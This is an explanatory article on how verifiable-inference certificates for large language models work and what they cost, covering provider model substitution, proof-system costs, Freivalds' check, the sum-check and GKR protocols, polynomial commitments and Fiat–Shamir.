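# How the cost of checkable certificates grows with the size of an AI computation

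## What is a certificate for an AI computation, and what does it cost?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The model's weights, or parameters, determine its behaviour and often number in the tens or hundreds of billions, so most people send their prompts to a provider that runs the model on its own machines. A customer who pays for a particular model has no direct way to tell whether that model wrote the reply. A certificate is data that the provider attaches to the reply so that the customer or an auditor can check, without redoing the whole computation, which model produced it.

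Providers have a financial motive to replace the model a customer requested with one that costs less to run, such as a smaller model or a quantized version (the same model with its weights rounded to fewer bits). This can be hard to detect from the output text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four open models from that of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of chance. There are signs that substitution happens among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 such services in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints belonging to three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a medical benchmark, one Google model scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through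 the resellers. A failed fingerprint test is evidence of substitution, not proof, and the other 14 services were not tested.

Statistical audits catch some of this. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one that scores 200 replies under the advertised model. When a provider diverted one request in ten to a cheaper model, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never in one of the others. The auditor needs the model's weights, and the result applies only to the batch as a whole, so it can't tell a customer whether a single important answer came from the advertised model. Safety auditors have a similar problem. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, points out in *AViD Workshop 2026* that test results for a model are of little use if the provider is running a modified version.

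### The claim

The shortest form of the claim to certify is that output *y* came from running committed weights *W* on input *x* under a declared sampling rule. Solberg (2026) gives the most complete version in *Sable*, a proof system for open-weight models. The five public parts of this version are a commitment to the weights (a short fingerprint that binds the provider to them), a decoding policy, the prompt, the generated tokens, and a random number that the customer chose. The claim is true if the fingerprint matches *W*, each token of *y* is the one the model produces from the prompt and the preceding tokens, and the reply ends where the policy requires.

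Some of these parts prevent the provider from cheating. Without a stopping rule, the first half of a valid answer would also be valid, so the provider could save money by cutting replies short. A model outputs probabilities, and ordinary serving software then draws a token at random. A provider that controlled the draw could also repeat it until it got a convenient reply. Solberg's scheme prevents this by hashing the customer's random number together with the prompt, the policy and the weight commitment, and using the result to fix every draw.

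The same weights and prompt can yield different tokens, because ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the chip's software and with how many requests the machine handles at once. Cryptographic certificates avoid this by certifying an integer model, a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic with every rounding step fixed in advance. The provider then has to serve that version.

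The claim does not cover whether *y* is true or safe. If the committed model outputs a made-up drug dosage, that output still gets a valid certificate. Certifying that an answer is correct is a separate problem with different costs.

The claim also doesn't establish which named model the weights belong to. A fingerprint of *W* shows that the provider used the same *W* each time, but somebody still has to establish that *W* is the advertised model. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) assigns this to a trusted registrar, who receives the weights before any request, checks them, fixes the commitment and publishes an identifier for the model. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint of an open-weight model from the public files, but for a secret model the customer has to rely on the registrar. Solberg adds that the customer must see the entire input, including any system prompt (standing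 instructions that a provider places ahead of the customer's text), because a certificate for a longer hidden input certifies a different claim. Solberg also notes that a provider can always refuse to answer.

### Provers, verifiers and what each can be sure of

The theory behind these certificates predates language models, and a standard toy example illustrates most of its terms. A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that he cannot tell apart, and a woman wants to convince him that their colours differ. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she answers correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he has good reason to believe her, but he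 still does not know which ball is red.

The woman is the prover and the man is the verifier. Completeness means an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Soundness means a false claim almost never passes. The soundness error is the largest chance that one does, which is one in a million here. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

With a language model, the provider is the prover, and whoever checks the certificate is the verifier. The prover works from a secret called the witness, which consists of all the intermediate values of the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual method. The prover writes the computation as a long list of algebraic equations, then convinces the verifier that it holds values satisfying all of them. For the matrix multiplications that make up most of a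 model, many systems use the interactive sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one random point.

A conversation between prover and verifier is awkward when thousands of people may want to check one reply, so practical systems remove it. The prover computes the verifier's random questions itself, by hashing its own messages so far, and publishes the result as a single message. A cheat can then retry in private, so these systems need soundness errors far smaller than one in a million. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, under standard assumptions about the hash function. At that error rate, a cheat who made 10¹⁸ attempts would have about a one in 10¹³ chance of succeeding.

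A certificate is succinct if it is much smaller, and much faster to check, than the computation it concerns. A SNARK, short for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is one such certificate. The word "argument" means that soundness is guaranteed only against cheats with limited computing power.

A commitment stops the prover from changing the data afterwards and lets the prover later open chosen parts and show that they match the fingerprint. The order of events is important, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the usual one, in which the provider first commits to a model and then proves, for each response, that this model produced the text.

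Commitments alone do not keep the weights secret. Each Sable certificate reveals every column of the encoded weights at 153 random positions, and Solberg calculates that someone with about 19,000 certificates could recover all the weights by linear algebra. This is harmless for a model that anyone can download, but a company whose weights are its main asset needs zero-knowledge proofs and a commitment that hides the weights.

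### Four costs

People often ask what a proof costs as if one number would answer, when there are at least four, and different parties pay them.

Larger certificates take more bandwidth to send and more space to store. Solberg reports a certificate of 134.8 MiB, or about 141 megabytes, for running a 4,096-token text through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. The text itself would take up roughly 16 kilobytes.

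The verifier needs 19 seconds on one processor core to check the same certificate. An auditor can easily wait that long, but a chat user would not tolerate the delay on every message.

The provider supplies the time and memory needed for proving. The Sable certificate takes 92.5 seconds to make on one graphics processor (GPU) and costs 6.4 cents. The proving overhead, which is the cost of making the certificate divided by the cost of running the model on the same text, is easier to compare across systems. Solberg puts it at 41 to 50 for Sable. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still gave 1,000 or more as typical of SNARKs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 for FlashProve.

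Memory matters as well as proving time, because without enough of it a certificate can't be produced at all. The witness is far bigger than the model. For one text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 600 billion values to commit to, nearly twenty for each weight. To save memory, Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values it can't store, but it still needs up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory alongside the GPU. When Xia and colleagues proved a fine-tuning step (a small adjustment of an existing model) for a 13-billion-parameter model, the job did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but ran to completion on an 80-gigabyte one.

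The fourth cost is setup, which the provider does once per model, mostly to commit to the weights. The survey by Xia and colleagues lists setup times of 156 to 554 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in one fine-tuning system. For a 70-billion-parameter model, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) keeps the integer weights on disk and commits to them in batches, on a 2-terabyte machine. Both setup costs are negligible when spread over millions of replies. But a provider that updates its weights every week has to repeat the setup every week, because a commitment applies only to one exact set of weights.

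A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. According to figures that Xia and colleagues collected, the older system zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model and produces a certificate of under 200 kilobytes. Sable's certificate is about 700 times larger, but Solberg finds that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Which system is preferable depends on whether the bottleneck is the provider's hardware or the customer's connection.

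### The size of the computation

To describe how these costs grow, we need to measure the size of the computation being certified. For a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a simple count of arithmetic operations is good enough. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations per token.

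Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, comes on top and has no weights of its own. In each layer, every pair of tokens costs about 4*d* operations, where *d* is the width of the model (how many numbers represent one token): 2*d* to compute how relevant one token is to the other, and 2*d* to mix in its content. A text of *T* tokens has about *T*²/2 such pairs, because attention in these models is causal and a token looks only backwards. Over *L* layers that makes 2*LdT*², and the total is

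2*NT* + 2*LdT*².

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the same two terms per token and leaves the embedding table (the list that turns tokens into numbers) out of *N*. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, derives the attention term the same way, including the halving for causality.

Take a model with *N* = 70 billion, *L* = 80 and *d* = 8,192.

| Tokens *T* | Work on the weights, 2*NT* | Attention, 2*LdT*² | Attention's share of the total |
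|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹² | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | about 9% |
| 107,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | half |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 90% |

The two terms are equal when *T* = *N*/(*Ld*), here about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Doubling the text a little more than doubles the work when the text is much shorter than this, and nearly quadruples it when the text is much longer.

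A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through a few of them, so *N* has to mean active parameters, the ones used for a given token. Llama 4 Maverick uses 16.15 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for any one token. It therefore performs about 32 billion operations per token, not counting attention, which is half as many as the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B, but the commitment still has to cover all 400.7 billion parameters.

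The formula counts the model's arithmetic and gives only a first estimate of the prover's work. For Qwen2.5-32B at 16,384 tokens, it puts attention at about a seventh of the total, whereas Solberg reports that attention is about half of the work at that length. The gap is probably because the formula ignores exponentials and roundings, which take a GPU almost no time but which a prover has to account for one by one.

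### Rerunning the model

The baseline for any certificate is the simplest check, which is to run the model again and compare the outputs. This needs no certificate and no proving. The checker has to repeat the whole computation, but it runs faster than the original generation because the text is already known, so the model can process it in one parallel pass (a prefill) instead of token by token. The checker must also hold the weights, about 140 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, and have hardware to run them. Anchuri and colleagues observe that the average user can't meet these requirements. Comparing token for token also works only if both sides compute in exactly the same way, which is the floating-point problem again.

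Rerunning the computation is usually the better option for someone who has the weights and a GPU. The proof takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself, so the run takes about two seconds and costs around a seventh of a cent. One processor core needs longer than that to check the Sable certificate. The certificate saves GPU time only when more than about 40 or 50 parties would otherwise each have rerun the same text. Outsiders cannot rerun a model whose weights are secret, so they must either rely on a certificate or take the provider's word.

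## How can a large matrix multiplication be checked without redoing it?

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a table of numbers representing the text, with one row per token, and multiplies it by several tables of weights. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) estimates that tensor cores, the parts of a GPU built for matrix products, do over 90% of the computing in frontier AI workloads. A certificate for a model can therefore take little compute only if checking that one matrix is the product of two others also takes little compute.

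Multiplying two square matrices *A* and *B* with *n* = 4,096 rows and columns takes about 2*n*³, or 1.4 × 10¹¹, operations. Each of the *n*² entries of the product *AB* requires *n* multiplications and about *n* additions. This matrix size is realistic for one layer of a mid-sized model processing a 4,096-token text.

The checks below work in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. Nothing is rounded, and division works for any divisor except zero. An integer model can be computed in such a field as long as *p* is large enough to represent its values.

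### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a matrix product takes far fewer operations than computing it. Suppose the verifier has *A*, *B* and a claimed product *C*. It picks a vector *r* of *n* random field elements and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Computing *Br* first gives a single column, and multiplying that by *A* gives another, so the verifier never computes *AB*. It does three matrix-vector products at 2*n*² operations each, about 10⁸ in total, which is roughly 1/1,400 of the operations needed for the full product.

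If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. If it is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in row *j* and column *k*. The check passes only if *Dr* is zero in every row. In row *j* this requires

*D*ⱼₖ*r*ₖ + (terms that do not involve *r*ₖ) = 0.

With all the other random numbers fixed, exactly one value of *r*ₖ solves the equation, and the verifier picks it with probability 1/*p*. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime, even if only one of the 16.8 million entries is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the same argument for vectors of zeros and ones. At most one of the two values of *r*ₖ hides the error, so each trial misses it at most half the time, and the chance that twenty trials all miss it is at most one in a million.

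On real hardware, the check saves less time than the operation count suggests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed ten repetitions of the check on several chips. With one vector processed at a time, the ten repetitions took 3% to 12% as long as the multiplication itself for matrices of 16,384 rows or more. Based on the operation count, they should have taken less than 0.2% as long. A matrix-vector product reads a whole matrix but does little arithmetic with each number, so the chip probably spends most of its time waiting for memory. Processing all ten vectors together made the check six to seven times faster on an Nvidia H100.

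*Maverick* (2026) points out that the check saves nothing on a single matrix-vector product, because multiplying by *r* takes as much computation as redoing the product. This matters during token-by-token generation, which consists of such products. An auditor with the finished text can avoid the problem by running a prefill, which processes the tokens together as one matrix.

The proof above also relies on exact arithmetic. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a floating-point variant in which a secure processor checks a GPU's work. It accepts any mismatch below a tolerance, so it misses errors smaller than that. The designers set the tolerance by measuring honest runs.

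The most serious limitation is that the verifier needs all three matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that a commitment to secret weights is not enough, because the commitment is only a fingerprint and the verifier can't multiply a fingerprint by *r*. Even when the weights are public, the provider has to send the intermediate results, which are large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 four-byte numbers takes up 67 megabytes. A model with 80 layers and seven weight matrices per layer would produce 560 such results, or about 38 gigabytes, for one text.

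### Why polynomials expose errors

To check the multiplication without receiving the intermediate matrices, the verifier must test a long list of numbers through a single value. Polynomials make this possible because two different ones rarely agree at the same point. Two different lines cross at most once, two different parabolas at most twice, and two different polynomials of degree *d* at most *d* times, even in a finite field. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. In a field of *p* elements, two different polynomials of total degree at most *d* (the largest sum of exponents in any one term) agree at a random point with probability at most *d*/*p*.

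The next step is to turn a list into a polynomial. Take the list *u* = (1, 2, 3, 4) and label its positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. The polynomial

*ũ*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 + 2*x*₁ + *x*₂

reproduces the list at those four labels. For example, *ũ*(1, 0) = 3, the third entry. It is the multilinear extension of the list. "Multilinear" means that no variable appears with an exponent above 1, and "extension" means that the polynomial also has values at points that are not labels, such as *ũ*(3, 4) = 11. Every list of 2ᵐ numbers has exactly one multilinear extension in *m* variables. To build it, multiply each entry by a product of factors that equals 1 at the entry's own label and 0 at all the others, then add everything up.

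Changing the last entry from 4 to 5 adds the term *x*₁*x*₂ to the polynomial. In the field with *p* = 101, the old and new polynomials differ at 10,000 of the 10,201 possible points (*x*₁, *x*₂). A verifier who compares them at one random point therefore misses the change less than 2% of the time, or about once in a billion times with a 31-bit prime, whereas comparing one random entry of the two lists would miss it three times out of four.

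### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the sum-check protocol in 1990. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial *g* over all 2ᵐ ways of setting its *m* variables to 0 or 1. The verifier checks this claim by evaluating *g* at only one point.

For example, let *p* = 101, *u* = (1, 2, 3, 4) as before, and *v* = (2, 5, 3, 6), with extension *ṽ* = 2 + *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. The prover claims that the dot product of *u* and *v* is 1·2 + 2·5 + 3·3 + 4·6 = 45. This is the sum of *g* = *ũ*·*ṽ* over the four labels.

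In round 1, the prover replaces *x*₁ with an unknown *X* and sums over *x*₂ only. It sends the result, *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = 12 + 17*X* + 4*X*². The verifier sets *X* to 0 and to 1, gets 12 and 33, and confirms that they add up to 45. It then sets *X* to a random number, say 3, and gets 99. The claim left to check is *g*(3, 0) + *g*(3, 1) = 99, which has two terms instead of four.

In round 2 the prover sends *g*(3, *X*) = 35 + 26*X* + 3*X*². Its values at 0 and 1 are 35 and 64, which add up to 99 as required. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and evaluates the polynomial there to get 187, which leaves a remainder of 86 when divided by 101. It then computes *g*(3, 4) itself from the two extensions. The result is 11 × 17 = 187, which leaves the same remainder, so the verifier accepts.

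The table sets this beside a prover who claims a total of 46.

| Step | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 45 | 46 |
| Round 1 polynomial | 12 + 17*X* + 4*X*² | 12 + 18*X* + 4*X*² |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 12 + 33 = 45 | 12 + 34 = 46 |
| Value at random point 3 | 99 | 102, remainder 1 |
| Round 2 polynomial | 35 + 26*X* + 3*X*² | 35 + 29*X* + 3*X*² |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 35 + 64 = 99 | 35 + 67 = 102, remainder 1 |
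| Value at random point 4 | 187, remainder 86 | 199, remainder 98 |
| Verifier's own value of *g*(3, 4) | 86: accept | 86: reject |

The cheat has to send a false polynomial in round 1, because the true one adds up to 45. The false and true polynomials agree at no more than two of the 101 possible values of *X*. Unless the verifier happens to pick one of those, the cheat starts round 2 with another false claim and has to send another false polynomial. After the last round, the verifier computes the true value itself and detects any remaining false claim. The cheat escapes with probability at most 2/101 per round, so at most 4/101 in total.

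For a polynomial in *m* variables with degree at most *d* in each, the protocol takes *m* rounds, and the prover sends *d* + 1 numbers per round. The soundness error is at most *md*/*p*, however much computing power a cheating prover has. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of soundness. The prover's work stays moderate because the number of terms halves in every round. The verifier does very little work apart from the final evaluation of *g*. Thaler (2023) notes in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that the verifier needs to know only the degree of *g* until that final step. The protocol can therefore be used on matrices the verifier has never seen.

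### Thaler's protocol for matrix products

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 2²⁴ entries. Twelve bits label the row and twelve the column, so its multilinear extension has 24 variables. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, based a protocol on the following identity for the extensions of *A*, *B* and *C* = *AB*:

*C̃*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *Ã*(*x*, *z*) · *B̃*(*z*, *y*).

Here *x* and *y* each stand for twelve variables, and the sum runs over all 4,096 twelve-bit labels *z*. When *x* and *y* are also labels, the identity is the ordinary row-times-column rule for multiplying matrices. Both sides are multilinear in *x* and *y*, and only one multilinear polynomial fits a given table of entries, so the identity holds at every other point.

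The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover sends the claimed product *C*.
2. The verifier picks random points *r* and *s*, of twelve field elements each, and computes *C̃*(*r*, *s*) from the claimed matrix.
3. Both parties run the sum-check protocol on *Ã*(*r*, *z*) · *B̃*(*z*, *s*). This polynomial has twelve variables and degree 2 in each, so there are 12 rounds of three numbers, or 36 field elements.
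4. The twelve random numbers from these rounds form a point *t*. The verifier computes *Ã*(*r*, *t*) and *B̃*(*t*, *s*), multiplies them and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

Fixing *r* collapses *A* into one list of 4,096 numbers, a weighted sum of its rows. Fixing *s* does the same to the columns of *B*. This leaves a dot product of two lists, as in the worked example but with 4,096 entries instead of four. Collapsing the matrices takes on the order of *n*² operations, so the prover has little to do beyond the multiplication, for which it can use any method. In Thaler's experiment with matrices of 2,048 rows, a simple program took 73.65 seconds to multiply them in a finite field, and computing the prover's messages took another 0.13 seconds. The same multiplication took 18.23 seconds in ordinary integers, so switching to field arithmetic added far more time than the proof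 did.

The protocol takes the verifier about as long as Freivalds' check, since evaluating three extensions at about 2*n*² operations each again comes to 10⁸, but it requires less communication. With a 31-bit prime, the 36 field elements fit into 144 bytes, whereas *C* takes 67 megabytes, and the prover doesn't have to send *C* when it is only an intermediate result. In Thaler's example, finding the diameter of a network with a million nodes involves multiplying huge matrices to get a single number. The protocol needs only kilobytes of communication for this, instead of the terabytes it would take to send the matrices.

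Real models don't always have dimensions that are powers of two. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for certifying fine-tuning, pads each matrix with zeros, so a width of 5,120 becomes 8,192. Its version of the protocol also sums over the row and column labels, which triples the number of rounds for square matrices.

### Challenges from a larger field

With a 31-bit prime, the sum-check part of the protocol has a soundness error of 12 × 2/2³¹ = 24/2³¹, or about one in 89 million. If the prover sends all of *C*, the random point in step 2 can also miss an error with the same probability, which doubles the total.

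This would be good enough in a live exchange, where a cheat gets one attempt, but not for a published certificate, where hashing replaces the verifier's questions and a cheat can retry in private. The cheat can keep altering a false polynomial until the hash gives one of the two values at which the error goes undetected. That takes about a billion hashes on average, which a GPU can compute in seconds.

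A much larger prime would fix this but slow all of the prover's arithmetic. According to *zkDuel* (2026), practical systems often do most of the arithmetic in a small field and draw only the challenges from a larger one, called an extension field. Its elements are groups of small-field numbers with their own multiplication rule, much as a complex number is a pair of real numbers. RISC Zero, a general-purpose proof system, uses groups of four 31-bit numbers. This gives about 2¹²⁴ possible challenges and reduces the error from 24/2³¹ to 24/2¹²⁴, or about one in 10³⁶. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) uses the same construction with a different 31-bit prime, because the bound for the small field alone is too weak for circuits of realistic size.

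The field must be large enough for the weakest step of the whole system. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for certifying commercial language-model services, starts from a 64-bit prime and allows each round an error of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁶. Pairs of 64-bit numbers would meet this target only if the numerator of the error (the 24 in the example above) stayed below about four million. The numerator for the table-lookup step is about 2³¹·⁸, nearly a thousand times too large, so the design uses groups of three.

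### Chaining the checks through a model

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to check a long computation by running one sum-check after another. Their method, the GKR protocol, treats the computation as a layered circuit. The first layer holds the input, and each gate in the later layers adds or multiplies two values from the layer before it.

The verifier works backwards from the output. It begins with the prover's claimed output and evaluates the multilinear extension of that output at a random point *z*. Write *W̃* for the extension of the values one layer closer to the input. The value at *z* should equal the sum, over all pairs of gates *b* and *c* in that layer, of

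add(*z*, *b*, *c*) · (*W̃*(*b*) + *W̃*(*c*)) + mult(*z*, *b*, *c*) · *W̃*(*b*) · *W̃*(*c*).

The polynomials "add" and "mult" describe the wiring. At gate labels, each equals 1 if a gate of that type connects those positions and 0 otherwise. After a sum-check on this expression, the verifier still needs the value of *W̃* at two random points, which it can't compute because it doesn't have the layer's values.

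The prover therefore states both values, and the two parties merge them into a single claim. The prover sends a one-variable polynomial that gives *W̃* along the line through the two points. The verifier checks that the polynomial matches the two stated values, then picks a random point on the line. This leaves a single claim about *W̃* at that point, and the procedure repeats for the next layer until it reaches the input, which the verifier knows.

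The verifier checks the extension at random points, which are almost never gate labels. One wrong gate changes the extension at nearly every point, so this check is likely to catch errors that spot-checking one gate per layer would usually miss.

For a layer of 2²⁴ values, the sum-check takes 48 rounds of three numbers each, and the line adds 25, for a total of 169 numbers. A circuit with a thousand such layers needs 169,000 numbers, or about 2.7 megabytes at 16 bytes each. Doubling the width adds only seven numbers per layer, while doubling the depth doubles the total. Communication and checking time therefore grow with the depth times the logarithm of the width, and the verifier also needs time to read the input and output. Thaler points out that this checking time assumes wiring regular enough for the verifier to evaluate "add" and "mult" quickly, and that most circuits with a repeating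 structure meet this condition.

Running GKR gate by gate on a matrix product would be wasteful, because for *n* = 4,096 the circuit has 6.9 × 10¹⁰ multiplication gates, whose values would take about 275 gigabytes to store. A system for language models can instead treat each matrix product as one step, check it with Thaler's protocol and keep GKR's backward order. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* does this for attention, where the model multiplies one table of activations (the numbers representing the text at that layer) by three weight matrices to get three new tables. Working backward, the protocol reaches one claim about each new table, and a matrix sum-check reduces each claim to one about the activations and one about the weights.

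To merge two claims about the same table, the system multiplies one by a fresh random number, adds the other and runs another sum-check. Two false claims cancel out with probability at most 1/*p*. The provider never sends the tables. The exponentials and rounding between the matrix products need a different technique.

Claims about activations are passed back from layer to layer until they reach the prompt, but claims about weights are not. For each weight matrix *W*, the verifier has to confirm the value of *W̃* at one random point, which depends on every weight in the matrix. Computing these values for a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 billion operations, as much as running the model on one token. The check therefore saves a lot of computation on a text of 4,096 tokens but none on a single token. An outsider can't compute the values if the weights are secret. Polynomial commitments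 let the prover compute them instead and prove that they match the fingerprint of the weights, so the verifier doesn't have to read the matrices.

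## How short can a certificate be, and what limits it?

The matrix checks require the verifier to exchange messages with the prover, and at the end the verifier still needs the value of each weight polynomial at a random point. A polynomial commitment supplies these values and the Fiat–Shamir transform removes the exchange, which makes the certificate a file that anyone can check.

### Opening a commitment at a random point

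A polynomial commitment lets the prover state the committed polynomial's value at any point and prove that this value is consistent with the fingerprint. The prover commits to the weights once per model and to the witness once per text.

Ligero, a proof system from 2017, started a family of schemes that need only a hash function and an error-correcting code. For a model with 2³⁴ weights, or about 17 billion, a scheme of this kind works as follows:

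1. The prover writes the weights into a table with 16,384 rows and about a million columns.
2. It stretches each row to four times its length with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the row as points on a polynomial and adds further points on the same polynomial. Any two different rows then differ in at least three quarters of their positions.
3. It hashes every column, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash, 32 bytes long, is the commitment.
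4. To open the commitment at a point, the prover adds up the original rows, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the point, and sends the resulting list of a million numbers.
5. The verifier stretches this list itself and picks 150 random columns for the prover to reveal. It checks each column against the Merkle tree, adds up its entries with the same factors and compares the sum with the stretched list. The list then gives it the value at the point.

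The list takes 17 megabytes at 16 bytes per number (the factors come from the larger field), and the columns take 10 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. The opening is therefore about 27 megabytes, while the weights would fill 69 gigabytes in the same format. A model with four times as many weights needs twice as many rows and twice as many columns, so the opening only doubles.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

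The verifier sends only random challenges in these protocols, so the prover can replace them with hashes of its own messages, as Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. The verifier recomputes the hashes when it reads the certificate. If the prover changes an earlier message, it gets a new, unpredictable challenge.

The hash has to cover the whole claim as well as the messages. If the hash left out the claimed output, a cheat could compute the challenges first and then solve for a false output that passes the check. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits found such omissions in several implementations of well-known proof systems.

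The usual security proof for the Fiat-Shamir transform treats the hash function as a perfectly random table, but no real program is one. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the transform can fail for GKR-type proofs, allowing a false claim to pass.

### From Kilian to interactive oracle proofs

Short certificates grew out of the 1992 PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. The theorem lets a prover rewrite any proof so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A false claim fails this test at least half the time, and repeating the test lowers the chance that it passes. But the rewritten proof is longer than the original, so sending it would save nothing.

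Joe Kilian solved this problem the same year. In his protocol, the prover keeps the long proof and sends only the root of a Merkle tree over it. The verifier then picks positions in the proof, and the prover reveals those entries with the hashes that connect them to the root. For a proof with 2⁴⁰ entries, connecting one entry to the root takes 40 hashes of 32 bytes each, so revealing 100 entries takes about 128 kilobytes. In 1994 Silvio Micali applied the Fiat–Shamir transform to Kilian's protocol, which replaced the exchange with a single short message from the prover.

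Writing out such a proof took far too much computation to be practical. Interactive oracle proofs, which two groups introduced in 2016, reduced the computation by bringing interaction back. The prover commits to several long messages, and the verifier sends random numbers between them and reads a few positions of each message at the end. Fiat–Shamir then removes the interaction.

FRI, a protocol from 2018, is the most widely used example. The prover commits to a long list of values of a polynomial *f* and must show that *f* has low degree. It splits *f* into its even and odd powers, *f*(*x*) = *e*(*x*²) + *x*·*o*(*x*²), receives a random number *z*, and commits to the values of *e* + *z*·*o*. This polynomial has half the degree and needs a list half as long. After about log *n* rounds, only a constant is left. The verifier spot-checks that each list follows from the one before. Each spot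 check reads from about log *n* lists and needs up to log *n* hashes for each, so FRI certificates grow with log² *n*. WHIR, from 2024, makes the code more redundant in each round, so later rounds need fewer spot checks.

### Growth rates of the main families

Other schemes use elliptic curves instead of hashes. A KZG commitment (named after Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg) represents a polynomial *f* as a single point on a curve. Because *f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*) is divisible by *x* − *z*, the prover can prove a value *f*(*z*) by committing to the quotient. The verifier checks the division with a pairing, an operation that multiplies two hidden numbers. Groth16, a complete proof system from 2016, also uses pairings, and its certificates consist of three curve points, or 192 bytes on a common curve. Both schemes need a setup in which someone generates a secret number, publishes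 values derived from it and then destroys the number, because anyone who keeps it can forge certificates.

Bulletproofs and Hyrax avoid the secret by relying only on the difficulty of the discrete-logarithm problem, which is to find how many times a curve point was added to itself, but their verifiers do more work. Brakedown is a variant of Ligero with a code that takes less time to compute.

The table gives growth rates at a fixed security level, where *n* is the number of committed values (for Groth16, the number of equations).

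| System | Certificate size | Checking time | Proving time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | constant | constant, plus the public input | *n* log *n*, with about *n* curve operations | pairings; secret setup for each circuit |
| KZG | constant | constant | *n* curve operations | pairings; one reusable secret setup |
| Bulletproofs | log *n* | *n* | *n* curve operations | discrete logarithm |
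| Hyrax | √*n* | √*n* | *n* curve operations | discrete logarithm |
| Ligero | √*n* | √*n* | *n* log *n* | hash function |
| Brakedown | √*n* | √*n* | *n* | hash function |
| FRI | log² *n* | log² *n* | *n* log *n* | hash function |
| WHIR | log² *n*, with fewer openings | log² *n* | *n* log *n* | hash function |

Apart from Groth16, the table covers only the commitment. A full certificate also contains the sum-check messages. For the multilinear polynomials in those messages, the usual version of KZG needs about log *n* curve points instead of one.

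The proving column leaves out a large difference in speed. A curve operation takes thousands of machine multiplications, while a hash-based prover does a few small-field operations per value. When a provider has tens of billions of values to commit to, this difference matters more than the factor log *n* does.

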